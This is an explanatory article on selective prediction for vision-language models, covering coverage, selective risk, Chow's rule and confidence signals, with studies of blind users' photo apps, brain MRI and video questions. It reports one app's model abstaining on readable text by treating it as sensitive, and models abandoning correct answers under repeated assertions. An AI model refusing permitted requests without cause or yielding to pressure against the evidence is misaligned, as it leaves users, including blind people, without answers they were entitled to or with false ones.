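# Selective prediction and deferral for multimodal models: when a visual answer should be accepted, reviewed or sent to a stronger system

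## Answering, abstaining and handing a question on

In selective prediction, a system accepts some of a model's answers and withholds the rest. It may abstain, leaving the withheld questions unanswered, or defer, passing them to a person or another model. The idea dates from the 1950s, when Chow (1957) worked out the optimum rule for a machine that reads printed characters and may reject some of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, introduced the term "selective classification" and described the trade-off between how much a system answers and how often it errs. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, then gave a method for trained neural networks that lets the user set the tolerable error rate in advance.

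The same problem arises when vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, answer questions about images, a task called visual question answering (VQA). Some of the people who most want these answers are blind and often cannot check them against the image.

### One photo, four outcomes

Suppose a blind woman photographs a box of tablets and asks her phone how strong they are. The label reads 100 mg, but the VLM answers "200 mg". *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found errors of this kind when 20 blind and low-vision people used an application running GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the application still has the same four options for handling an answer like "200 mg".

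The model can answer, in which case the woman hears the wrong dose. It can abstain, perhaps with a request for a better photo. It can also defer to a person, who reads the label out, or to a stronger model, which costs more to run and may still misread the label.

Existing services already do some of this. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the help page for an assistant that describes photos to blind users, says the assistant will ask for another picture if the first is out of focus, and on iPhones will sometimes suggest calling a sighted volunteer. The same page tells users not to rely on the assistant at all for medicines or dosages. This blanket rule excludes easy, sharply printed labels along with smudged ones, which selective prediction tries to separate. Aira's *Introducing Project Astra* describes Aira Verify, a check in which a human interpreter reviews an AI response and confirms or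 corrects it. The user has to request the review, so she must already suspect a mistake.

*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists four drawbacks of human help: people must be paid, can take several minutes to answer, aren't always available, and may see private details such as credit card numbers.

Handing a question to a stronger model is usually quicker, but the result depends on what the system hands over. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) traces the errors of a phone-based reader in which a text-recognition stage feeds a small language model. Of 45 handwritten medication entries, 43 never reached the language model in readable form, and substituting a larger language model did not help with handwriting. Better cropping and a two-billion-parameter VLM that re-read the cropped prescription lines together recovered 20 of the 45.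 The developers replaced the pipeline for every input rather than deferring individual questions, but the result suggests that a stronger model needs the image itself and gains little from a weaker system's transcript of it.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve

A selective system has an answering model, a confidence score and a threshold. The answering model takes an image and a question and produces an answer. The confidence score $s$ is a number used to rank answers from most to least trustworthy. The system accepts an answer if $s$ is at or above the threshold $t$, and otherwise abstains or defers. The score can come from the answering model or from a selector, a separate model trained to predict whether the answer is correct.

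For $n$ questions, let $a_i = 1$ if the system accepts its answer to question $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\ell_i = 1$ if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i}.$$

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Withheld answers don't count toward selective risk, even if they would have been wrong. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) applied both measures to VQA in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, and say they were the first to do so.

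In this example, ten answers sorted from most to least confident turn out right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Lowering the threshold accepts them one at a time. The last column shows what the risk would be if the score had ranked all six right answers first.

| Answers accepted | Latest answer | Errors so far | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ordering |
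|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | right | 0 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 1 | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | right | 1 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | right | 1 | 60% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | wrong | 2 | 70% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 8 | right | 2 | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 9 | wrong | 3 | 90% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | wrong | 4 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Here it lies flat at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25%, slides down to 16.7% at 60%, jumps again to 28.6%, dips slightly, and then climbs to 40%, which is just the model's ordinary error rate. Each wrong answer lifts the curve and each right one lowers it, unless it is already at zero. So the curve isn't monotone, although it usually rises overall if the score is any good. (AURC and AUGRC, two areas under curves of this kind, compress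 the whole picture into one number.)

Coverage at risk, or C@R, is the largest coverage at which selective risk stays at or below a stated limit. With a limit of 20%, C@R is 60%. The curve rises above the limit at 40% coverage but is back within it at 50%, so an engineer who lowered the threshold step by step and stopped at the first breach would get only 30% coverage, half the C@R.

The example is also fragile because the sample is small. If the sixth and seventh answers swapped places, C@20% would fall from 60% to 50%. Larger test sets smooth most of the curve, but not the part with strict error limits. Under a 1% limit, a single error exceeds the limit unless the system has accepted at least 100 answers.

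In the diary study, participants asked 549 questions that their photos could answer, and the application replied to 468 of them. Of those replies, 122 contained something false. Coverage was therefore about 85% and selective risk about 26% (calculated from the study's counts). For questions about text, the largest category and the one that includes medicine labels, coverage drops to 76% and risk rises to 46%.

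The application abstained more often on text questions, but this probably did little to filter out misreadings. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that most of these abstentions came from the model treating the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, the application still produced confident-sounding answers. A refusal on privacy grounds lowers coverage just as an abstention from uncertainty does, but there is no reason to expect it to lower risk.

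### Chow's rule

A risk limit is one way to pick a point on the curve. Another is to put a price on each outcome. Let a right answer cost nothing, an accepted error cost 1, and a deferral cost $d$, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $1 - p$ on average and deferring costs $d$. Accepting is at least as cheap when

$$1 - p \le d, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p \ge 1 - d.$$

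This is Chow's rule. In 1957, Chow framed the problem as minimising either the expected risk, under weights fixed beforehand, or the error rate at a given rejection rate. He developed the relation between errors and rejections further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

The decision depends only on $d$, which is how bad it is not to answer relative to answering wrongly. If telling the woman the wrong dose is fifty times as bad as making her wait for a volunteer, then $d = 0.02$ and the system should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 98%. For the colour of a shirt, $d$ might be 0.5, and a 50% chance of being right would be enough. The value of $d$ also depends on where the question goes. An abstention leaves the woman without an answer, a person takes time and money, and a stronger model takes computation. When the question goes to a person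 or a stronger model, $d$ also has to include the errors that recipient is expected to make.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare this version, which penalises each rejection, with two others, one that maximises coverage under a risk limit and one that minimises risk under a coverage floor. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy. The system ranks inputs by expected loss, accepts those below a threshold that depends on the version, and rejects those above it. It may toss a coin for inputs exactly at the threshold.

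On the ten answers, a deferral cost of 0.2 and a risk limit of 20% lead to different coverage, although they look as though they should match. At $d = 0.2$, deferring everything has a total cost of 2.0. Accepting three answers brings the total to 1.4 (no errors, seven deferrals), accepting six to 1.8 (one error, four deferrals), and accepting all ten to 4.0. The total is therefore lowest at 30% coverage, while the 20% risk limit allowed 60%. Accepting six answers gives the lowest total only when a deferral costs between a third and a half as much as an error.

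The reason is that Chow's rule tests every answer separately, while a risk limit constrains only the average. Very safe answers lower the average, which lets the system accept others that are individually riskier than the limit. In the proof by Franc and colleagues, the threshold on expected loss equals the target risk plus a term that is never negative. This hardly matters for the shirt, but it might for the tablets, since a 20% limit on average risk can allow the system to accept a reading of the label that is more likely wrong than right, as long as it also answers enough easy questions.

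### Why the order matters more than the numbers

The risk-coverage curve depends only on how the scores order the answers. Squaring the ten scores, or squeezing them all between 0.90 and 0.99 without reordering them, leaves the curve unchanged. A score can therefore be perfectly calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match the observed frequencies of being right, and still be useless for choosing which answers to accept. A model that gave all ten answers a score of 0.6 would be calibrated on this set, because six of them are right, but its scores would give the system no way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

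Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective classifiers with an ideal that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a model has accuracy $A$ with no abstention, this perfect ordering gives accuracy 1 up to coverage $A$, and $A/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. In the ten-answer example, it would raise C@20% from 60% to 70% without changing any answers. They bound the gap between a real system and this ideal by a sum of terms for irreducible ambiguity in the data, the limits of the answering model, bad ordering, finite samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. A better confidence score mainly reduces the ordering term. Their experiments use classifiers on synthetic, image and text data, so they are indirect evidence for VLMs, though the argument about ordering also applies outside classification.

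A more accurate VQA model can be worse at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Whitehead and colleagues compared two VQA systems of that period, using each model's highest answer probability as its confidence score. CLIP-ViL was right 70.0% of the time and ViLBERT 67.5%, but at a 1% risk limit CLIP-ViL could answer only 6.8% of questions, compared with 7.5% for ViLBERT. With perfect ranking, both could have answered more than 60% at that limit.

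Recalibrating a model leaves its curve unchanged if the transformation preserves the order of the scores. The usual example is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw answer scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. But it can change the order when there are more than two possible answers, because the top probability also depends on the number of rivals. For example, an answer with a single rival 1 point behind it in raw score has a probability of 0.73, and an answer with ten rivals 3.4 points behind has a probability of 0.75. Dividing the raw scores by 2 changes these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.35, which reverses their order. Whitehead and colleagues' reason for leaving temperature scaling out of their experiments, that it has no effect on the curve, is therefore slightly too strong. Rabanser and Papernot cite conflicting earlier findings on whether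 calibration helps abstention, and conclude that order-preserving calibration has limited impact because it rarely changes the ranking.

Chow's rule, by contrast, needs accurate probabilities, because it compares each score with $1 - d$. Suppose the ten answers have scores running from 0.99 down to 0.90. The ranking is as good as before, but at $d = 0.2$ every score is above the threshold of 0.8, so the system accepts all ten, for a total loss of 4.0. Deferring all ten would have given a loss of 2.0. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* points out that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes separate thresholds for different classes and tests them on remote-sensing images.

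If a model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, a developer can try different thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest loss. This works with any score that ranks well, but the chosen threshold depends on those examples and on that value of $d$. With calibrated probabilities, the developer can adjust the threshold when the value of a volunteer's time changes, without repeating the search.

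### What visual answers add

Answers about images often fall between right and wrong, so the selective risk depends heavily on which ones count as errors. In the diary study, 79 of the 468 replies were wholly wrong, 43 mixed true and false information, and 35 were true but incomplete. Counting only the wholly wrong replies gives a selective risk of 17%. Adding the mixed ones gives the 26% above, and adding the incomplete ones gives 34%. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), users of photo-description tools rated accurate captions that left out critical information as the most frequent kind of error with products, ahead of inaccurate captions.

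VQA benchmarks with short answers handle this by giving credit for agreement with people. Ten annotators answer each question, and the standard VQA accuracy of a model's answer is

$$\text{Acc} = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{number of annotators who gave that answer}}{3},\; 1\right),$$

averaged over the ten ways of choosing nine annotators out of the ten. Working through the average, an answer that matches one annotator scores 0.3, two 0.6, three 0.9, and four or more 1. Selective risk then uses $\ell_i = 1 - \text{Acc}_i$ in place of a plain 0 or 1.

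Partial credit can have a large effect on a curve. Suppose two annotators had given the same answer as the model on the fourth of the ten questions, so its loss is 0.4 instead of 1. The risk at 80% coverage is then 1.4/8, or 17.5%, and C@20% rises from 60% to 80%. Whether partial credit is an improvement depends on the question, because the formula measures agreement among people and not what a mistake would do to the person asking. If two of ten annotators misread a blurred "100 mg" as "200 mg", a model that makes the same mistake scores 0.6.

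Confidence scores are harder to define for longer free-form answers. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing Chow, that with a fixed list of possible answers, the highest calibrated probability is the optimal score. Captions have no such list to normalise over, and several different sentences may describe an image equally well. Even with a fixed list, synonyms can cause a milder version of this problem by splitting the probability between them, which makes a correct answer look uncertain.

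Some questions can't be answered from the photo. Gurari and colleagues collected more than 31,000 questions that blind people had asked about their own pictures, and crowd workers judged about 28% of them unanswerable. The workers could mark the image as too poor to use or the question as one the image doesn't answer. "What type of pills are these?" received the first label. A system should decline such questions, and *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for automatic judges of visual assistance, lists a definitive answer to a blurry or ambiguous image as a failure. Deferral may not help here, since a stronger model or a volunteer who receives the same blurred photo has little more information. A new photo is often better, if the person knows what to change. One respondent in *It's trained by non-disabled people* complained that tools report a bad photo without explaining how to fix it, which is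 of little use to someone blind from birth.

False premises are harder to catch because the photo and the question can each be fine on their own. For example, the woman might send a sharp photo of a label that lists one medicine and ask for the dose of the second. Whitehead and colleagues show a false-premise question on which the model's top probability was high enough for it to answer, wrongly, while a trained selector led it to abstain. This is a single hand-picked case, but it suggests why checking only the image quality or only the question's wording won't be enough.

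People ask several questions about one picture. Participants in the diary study asked 626 questions in 375 conversations, with up to seven in one conversation. The application sent the model the image and the chat so far with every message. If glare hides the lower half of the label, the model may misread the dose, the expiry date and the warnings. Such questions form a group, which is a set of examples that are not independent because they share a source. Ten answers about one photo therefore provide less evidence about a threshold than ten answers about ten photos.

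## Trusting the answering model's own confidence

A model's own confidence is the easiest score for a selective system to obtain. It comes with the answer or takes a few more short calls to the same model, so developers don't have to train or maintain a second one. It often works on questions like those the developer used to set the threshold. In the video study described below, it cut the error rate from 24% to 9% while the system still answered almost two thirds of the questions.

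More elaborate scores don't always beat the model's own confidence. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compared nine confidence scores on medical image questions, using five open-weight VLMs. Two of the scores were calculated directly from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. With one threshold for all five models and a guaranteed 20% error limit, these two let through at least as many answers on each of three datasets as any of four probes that the researchers had trained on everyday photographs. But the best coverage was only 11.5%, and on one dataset no score let any answers through.

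### How each signal works

A VLM writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the answer is a single letter chosen from $K$ options, the developer takes the raw scores $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ of those letters, turns them into probabilities and keeps the highest:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad s = \max_i p_i.$$

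A free-text answer has no list of options, so the usual substitute is the mean log-likelihood of its $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, given the image and question $x$:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Token entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose. At each step it is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Averaging it over the answer and reversing the sign gives a confidence score.

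Averaging over tokens can hide a model's doubt about the key part of an answer, because extra words it is sure of raise the average. Suppose a model misreads the tablet label and writes "200 mg" as three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95. The mean log-likelihood is −0.22, equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.80. If the model instead writes "The label says 200 mg" and gives each of the three extra words a probability of 0.99, the typical token probability rises to 0.89, even though the model is just as unsure about the dose.

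P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, and measuring it takes a second call. The developer shows the model its answer, asks whether it is correct, and computes $P(\text{True}) / (P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False}))$ from the next-token probabilities. A stated percentage is simpler, since the developer only asks the model for a number along with the answer. To measure agreement, the developer asks the same question several times with some randomness, groups answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share that match the chosen answer. A variant rephrases the question each time. The developer can also let the model abstain by adding a line to the prompt such as "if you cannot tell, answer unknown". The model then either answers or abstains, which gives only one point on the risk-coverage curve and no threshold to adjust.

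| Signal | Extra cost | Needs token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | none | yes |
| Mean token log-likelihood | none | yes |
| Token entropy | none | yes, for the whole vocabulary |
| P(True) | one short call | yes |
| Stated percentage | a few more tokens | no |
| Agreement across samples or rephrasings | often 10 to 20 calls | no |
| Permission to abstain | one line in the prompt | no |

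The last three signals need only the model's text input and output, so they work through any commercial interface. The others depend on what the provider exposes. Ferdous (2026) notes in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* that an earlier study of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus had to rely on stated confidence because token probabilities were unavailable. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, obtained them for Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's Vertex AI service, but only for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. That is enough for a multiple-choice letter, but entropy over the full vocabulary can only be approximated. For interfaces that hide the probabilities, *Selective Prediction For Open-Ended Question Answering in Black-Box Vision-Language Models* proposes checking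 whether the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased, and reports that this identifies risky questions even on unfamiliar and adversarial data.

Sampling also generates fewer tokens than the number of calls suggests. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens that models generated per closed question (one with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no). Ten sampled answers took a total of 29 tokens, and one answer with a stated confidence took 26. If the model reasons in writing before each sample, the total rises to about 1,460. These counts exclude image processing.

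### The video study

Ortiz tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now several generations old, on 300 five-option questions about short clips from NExT-QA, a video question-answering benchmark. The questions were split equally among causes, the order of events and plain description. The model received 15 to 18 frames per clip and returned an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
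|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.63 | 263 | 87.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.71 | 191 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 189 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 52 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

Ortiz calls the curve smooth, but it moves in steps because the model mostly used a few round values such as 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 removes two answers, and raising it to 0.92 removes another 137. Still, the model was wrong less often when it was more confident. The counts imply that 1 of the 52 most confident answers was wrong, against 16 of the 137 at the next level and 29 of the 72 that drop out between thresholds of 0.63 and 0.71. The thresholds and error rates come from the same 300 questions, so the results would probably be a little worse on a new set.

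Ortiz then cut the evidence by two thirds, to six frames per clip. With no threshold, the error rate rose to 27.4%. With a confidence threshold of 0.71, the error rate was practically unchanged at 9.3%, and coverage fell to 53.7%. Ortiz counts this as a failure because the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 despite the lost frames.

That standard seems too strict for selective prediction. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points, so a score that tracked correctness should have fallen by about the same amount, and mean stated confidence fell by about three points. The error rate held steady while coverage fell, which is what a developer would want from a threshold. Ortiz acknowledges that clips are often repetitive, so fewer frames don't necessarily mean proportionally less information.

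Two details are more worrying than the headline result. For descriptive questions, coverage at 0.71 stayed at 81%, but errors among the 81 accepted answers rose from 6 to 11, an increase that the stable overall rate did not show. In a separate run, the model answered with a single letter, and the probability of that letter was used as its confidence. Showing the model only the first half of each clip lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the mean top probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

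### Permission to answer "unknown"

The simplest intervention is to tell the model in the prompt that it may answer "unknown", which can be very effective for ordinary photographs. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (first circulated in 2025 as *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*), Wang and Nalisnick (2026) asked six VLMs to sort images into ten everyday categories, such as cats and automobiles. Accuracy fell as the images became noisier. When the prompt allowed "unknown" as an answer, the models rejected more of the noisy images, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher.

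In a second test, 1,200 of 3,000 photos belonged to none of the ten categories. GPT-4o mini rejected 97% of these 1,200, and 96% of its rejections were correct. For all six models, at least 96% of rejections were correct, so none was refusing indiscriminately, but the weakest failed to reject more than a quarter of the photos that fit no category.

The same instruction failed in two ways on specialist images. Wang and Nalisnick mixed 1,000 real heart traces (ECGs) with 500 images of random lines. GPT-4o mini rejected every random image, but it also rejected about 890 of the real traces, so only 36% of its rejections were random images. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did nearly as badly, while an older, much smaller Qwen model was almost perfect. A developer couldn't have predicted this from model size or from the results on photographs.

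The other failure was on 5,000 telescope images of galaxies. The models' accuracy fell as human annotators disagreed more about a galaxy's shape, but letting the models abstain helped only marginally. Averaging the probabilities over several randomly generated answers didn't reveal the problem either. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that a model without the relevant expertise can't recognise an ambiguous case. They propose checking for this without labels by having the model caption each image 20 times and measuring how much the captions differ. The captions differed for noisy photographs, and more so for those the model later rejected. They stayed similar for ambiguous galaxies, which predicted that abstention would fail.

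### Eight models and 3,888 brain scans

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of stated confidence. The researchers gave eight open-weight VLMs 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans and asked for two things on each slice: whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and a confidence from 0 to 100. Of these slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients who had been treated for glioma, a kind of brain tumour, and 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers. The researchers counted a patient slice as positive if the expert outlines of tumour or treatment-related change covered at least 25 pixels, which made 840 slices positive. They counted every volunteer slice as negative.

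For each model, they tried every threshold and reported C@R at limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. They chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right, which makes the confidence score look better than it is, so a coverage of zero is strong evidence against the score. The last column of the table gives the best result for a rule that ignores confidence and accepts all "tumour" answers, all "no tumour" answers, or every answer.

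| Model, on patients' slices | C@5% | C@10% | C@20% | Ignoring confidence, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0 | 24.4% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0 | 0 | 57.8% | 0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | at most 2.5% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Gemma-3-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No model had a single threshold that met the 5% limit on the patients. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% of slices and every other model kept at most 2.5%.

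The models were also bad at the task. The most accurate, Qwen3.6-27B, was right on 66.3% of patient slices, less than the 69.7% it would have scored by always answering "tumour". But low accuracy alone doesn't explain the zeros. If its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, Qwen3.6-27B could have accepted about 70% of slices under a 5% error limit. The models' confidence scores failed to rank their answers well. The stated confidence of MedGemma-4B, a model with extra medical training, averaged 0.95 even though it missed more than half of the lesions. Qwen3.6-27B found large lesions almost twice as often as the smallest ones, but its mean confidence was 0.96 for the large lesions and 0.95 for the smallest.

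### Confidence in an answer, or in a kind of answer

A model's confidence score might be higher for right answers because it reflects something about the individual scan. Or the score might be higher for "tumour" than for "no tumour", in a population where "tumour" is usually right. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate these two effects by splitting the covariance between confidence and correctness, which is positive when high confidence tends to go with right answers and negative when it tends to go with wrong ones.

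Let $c$ be the stated confidence, and let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $q$ be the share of "tumour" answers, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the mean confidence of "tumour" and "no tumour" answers. PPV and NPV are the shares of "tumour" and "no tumour" answers that are right. Then

$$\text{Cov}(c,z) = q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\text{PPV}-\text{NPV}) + q\,\text{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{tumour}) + (1-q)\,\text{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{no tumour}).$$

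This is the law of total covariance, applied to the two possible answers. The first term comes from differences between the answers, and is positive if the model is more confident in whichever answer is more often right in that population. The other two terms come from differences within each answer. For example, the "tumour" term is positive if correct "tumour" answers have higher confidence than mistaken ones.

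For Gemma-4-12B, the within-answer part appears to be close to zero. Across both populations combined, its mean confidence was 0.969 for correct "tumour" answers and 0.970 for false alarms, and 0.905 for "no tumour" answers whether right or wrong. These pooled means give the following approximation of the part between answers.

- Among the patients, 51.9% of answers were "tumour". About 83% of these were right, compared with 44% of the "no tumour" answers. The term is 0.519 × 0.481 × 0.065 × (0.826 − 0.443), or about +0.006.
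- Among the volunteers, 47.5% of answers were "tumour". All of these were wrong and every "no tumour" was right, so the term is 0.475 × 0.525 × 0.065 × (0 − 1), or about −0.016.

In both groups the model is a little more confident when it answers "tumour", but that answer tends to be right in one group and wrong in the other, so the correlation changes sign. Among the volunteers, each kind of answer is either always right or always wrong, so the within-answer terms are zero for any score. The correlation there shows only which answer the model gives more confidently. For Gemma-4-12B it was −0.82.

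The sign changed for all eight models, although one of the correlations was close to zero for two of them. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues had the detailed averages for only four models, and a small within-answer signal in one of these, InternVL2.5-8B, went against the pattern. They call this part of the analysis exploratory.

The split also explains the last column of the table. MedGemma-4B's "tumour" answers were wrong about 16% of the time, so accepting all of them meets a 20% error limit and covers 35.2% of slices. But the model appears to be more confident in its "no tumour" answers, which were wrong 62% of the time. A confidence threshold therefore accepts those first, and no setting meets the limit. (The researchers inferred which answer had higher confidence from the volunteers and assumed that the same held for the patients.) Gemma-4-12B is more confident in its "tumour" answers, so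 its threshold does nearly as well as accepting all of them. Presumably its least confident "tumour" answers score no higher than some "no tumour" answers, so the threshold can't accept the former without also accepting some of the latter.

Confidence had some value. Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers were wrong 17% of the time as a class, so keeping a quarter of all slices at a 10% limit required confidence to separate some of the more reliable answers from the rest. A small average effect can hide a useful group of very confident answers. Confidence contributed less to Qwen3.6-27B's 57.8% against zero at the 20% limit than the gap suggests, because the model's "tumour" answers missed the limit by only about a quarter of a percentage point and the threshold had to remove only a few of them.

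The rule that ignores confidence is a baseline that a confidence score should beat, and nobody should deploy it as it stands. Its success depends on 70% of the patient slices being positive. When Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reweighted the patient data so that only 10% of slices were positive, the error rate among Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers rose from 17% to 81%. Testing on healthy people would also be misleading. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit on the healthy volunteers without deferring anything, because it rarely reported a tumour in them, but it missed more than half of the patients' lesions.

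There are reasons to doubt the exact zeros. The reference labels come from outlines that experts drew using several types of scan, so a lesion may be invisible on the one slice a model saw, and a few wrong labels can push the error rate above a 5% limit. The researchers repeated the test for four models using large lesions and negatives well away from any outlined area. Coverage at the 5% limit was still zero, but GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage at the 20% limit rose from 2.5% to 56%, so results at looser limits are sensitive to which cases are tested. The researchers give no uncertainty intervals for coverage, although many slices come from the same patient.

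### The same problem in other tasks

Overconfidence is common in medical VQA. *Answer or Defer?* builds on *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), an audit of six VLMs on brain MRI in which mean confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. Byun and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three medical benchmarks. Confidence, measured by agreement across 20 samples, exceeded accuracy in every model, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 95% confidence and 65% accuracy. Larger models were usually more accurate but not reliably better calibrated.

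A model can be overconfident and still rank its answers well, so these gaps don't show whether a threshold would work. The geometry study, *Cheap When Confident*, addresses that question more directly by comparing Claude Haiku with Pixtral-12B on diagram problems from MathVerse, a benchmark of visual mathematics. Both models were 67% to 69% accurate, but their confidence on wrong answers averaged 0.70 for Claude Haiku and 0.94 for Pixtral. Thresholding raised Claude Haiku's accuracy from 72% to 80% at 60% coverage and to 86% at 40%. Pixtral gave 63% of its answers the same top value, so no threshold could bring its coverage below 63%, and its accuracy never exceeded 75%. Four rounds of feedback on their answers didn't make either model's confidence more useful.

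The percentages are rough because there were only 40 questions. At 40% coverage, that leaves 16 answers, so one more or one fewer correct answer changes accuracy by about six points. The clustering of confidence scores at a single value is harder to attribute to chance. A developer can check for it in minutes, without labels, by counting how many different confidence values a model produces.

The problem may persist in newer models. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), whose tests include Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, measured confidence before and after models saw other answers to the same spatial or physical problem. Models often changed their answers, but no model's mean confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition. The study reports that three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer with little change in its confidence.

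### Better questions, or a better signal

Most of this evidence concerns one signal, the confidence percentage the model states, which is arguably the weakest. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues say their results don't show that uncertainty estimates fail in general, and they propose testing token likelihood and agreement across samples on their scans next.

Ferdous compared stated confidence with mean token probability in two small VLMs, using 100 food photos that he blurred, compressed, darkened and otherwise degraded. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 across all conditions. He used AUROC to measure how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is guessing. On clean photos, token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 and stated confidence 0.49, but the model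 was 99% accurate there, so the comparison rests on about one error. Strong glare produced about 13 errors and gives better evidence for the same conclusion, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.69. The advantage disappeared in the darkest photos, where accuracy fell to 22%, both signals stayed high, and token probability's AUROC was 0.62. Ferdous recommends checking image brightness before running the model.

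Byun and colleagues tried to improve calibration by changing the prompt. They tested step-by-step reasoning, warnings about penalties for wrong answers, asking for confidence in words, and two-stage questioning, but none helped consistently. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each helped a little. Fitting a correction to the scores on labelled examples worked far better. It cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on open-ended questions from 0.42 to 0.04, but it did not change how answers ranked by confidence.

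Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement can change how answers are ranked by confidence, usually for the better. On open-ended questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.76 for InternVL3-8B, compared with 0.61 for the model's stated confidence. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the figures were 0.71 and 0.60. Stated confidence did better for Qwen3-VL-8B, at 0.71 against 0.64 for agreement. Agreement also misses repeated errors, since a model that misreads a smudged label the same way 20 times will look certain.

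How well P(True) works varies even more from case to case. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026), a text-only study of multiple-choice questions, found that P(True) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's AUROC on science questions from 0.56, with length-averaged likelihood, to 0.89. On questions about common misconceptions, AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.67, and it fell for two other models. A model that gives a myth as its answer will probably also rate it true when asked to check. On images, P(True) has one advantage. Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced the medical images in one benchmark with unrelated photos. Some answers stayed the same, so the image had evidently not determined them. Of the scores compared, only P(True) was lower for these answers.

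Some of the missing information may already be inside the model. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 1,404 pairs of physics videos in which one small change makes the outcome impossible to determine. The models seldom abstained when they should have, yet a linear classifier trained on their internal states could distinguish answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Using that signal means training a selector, which requires labelled examples and access to the model's internal states.

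## Training a separate judge of the answer

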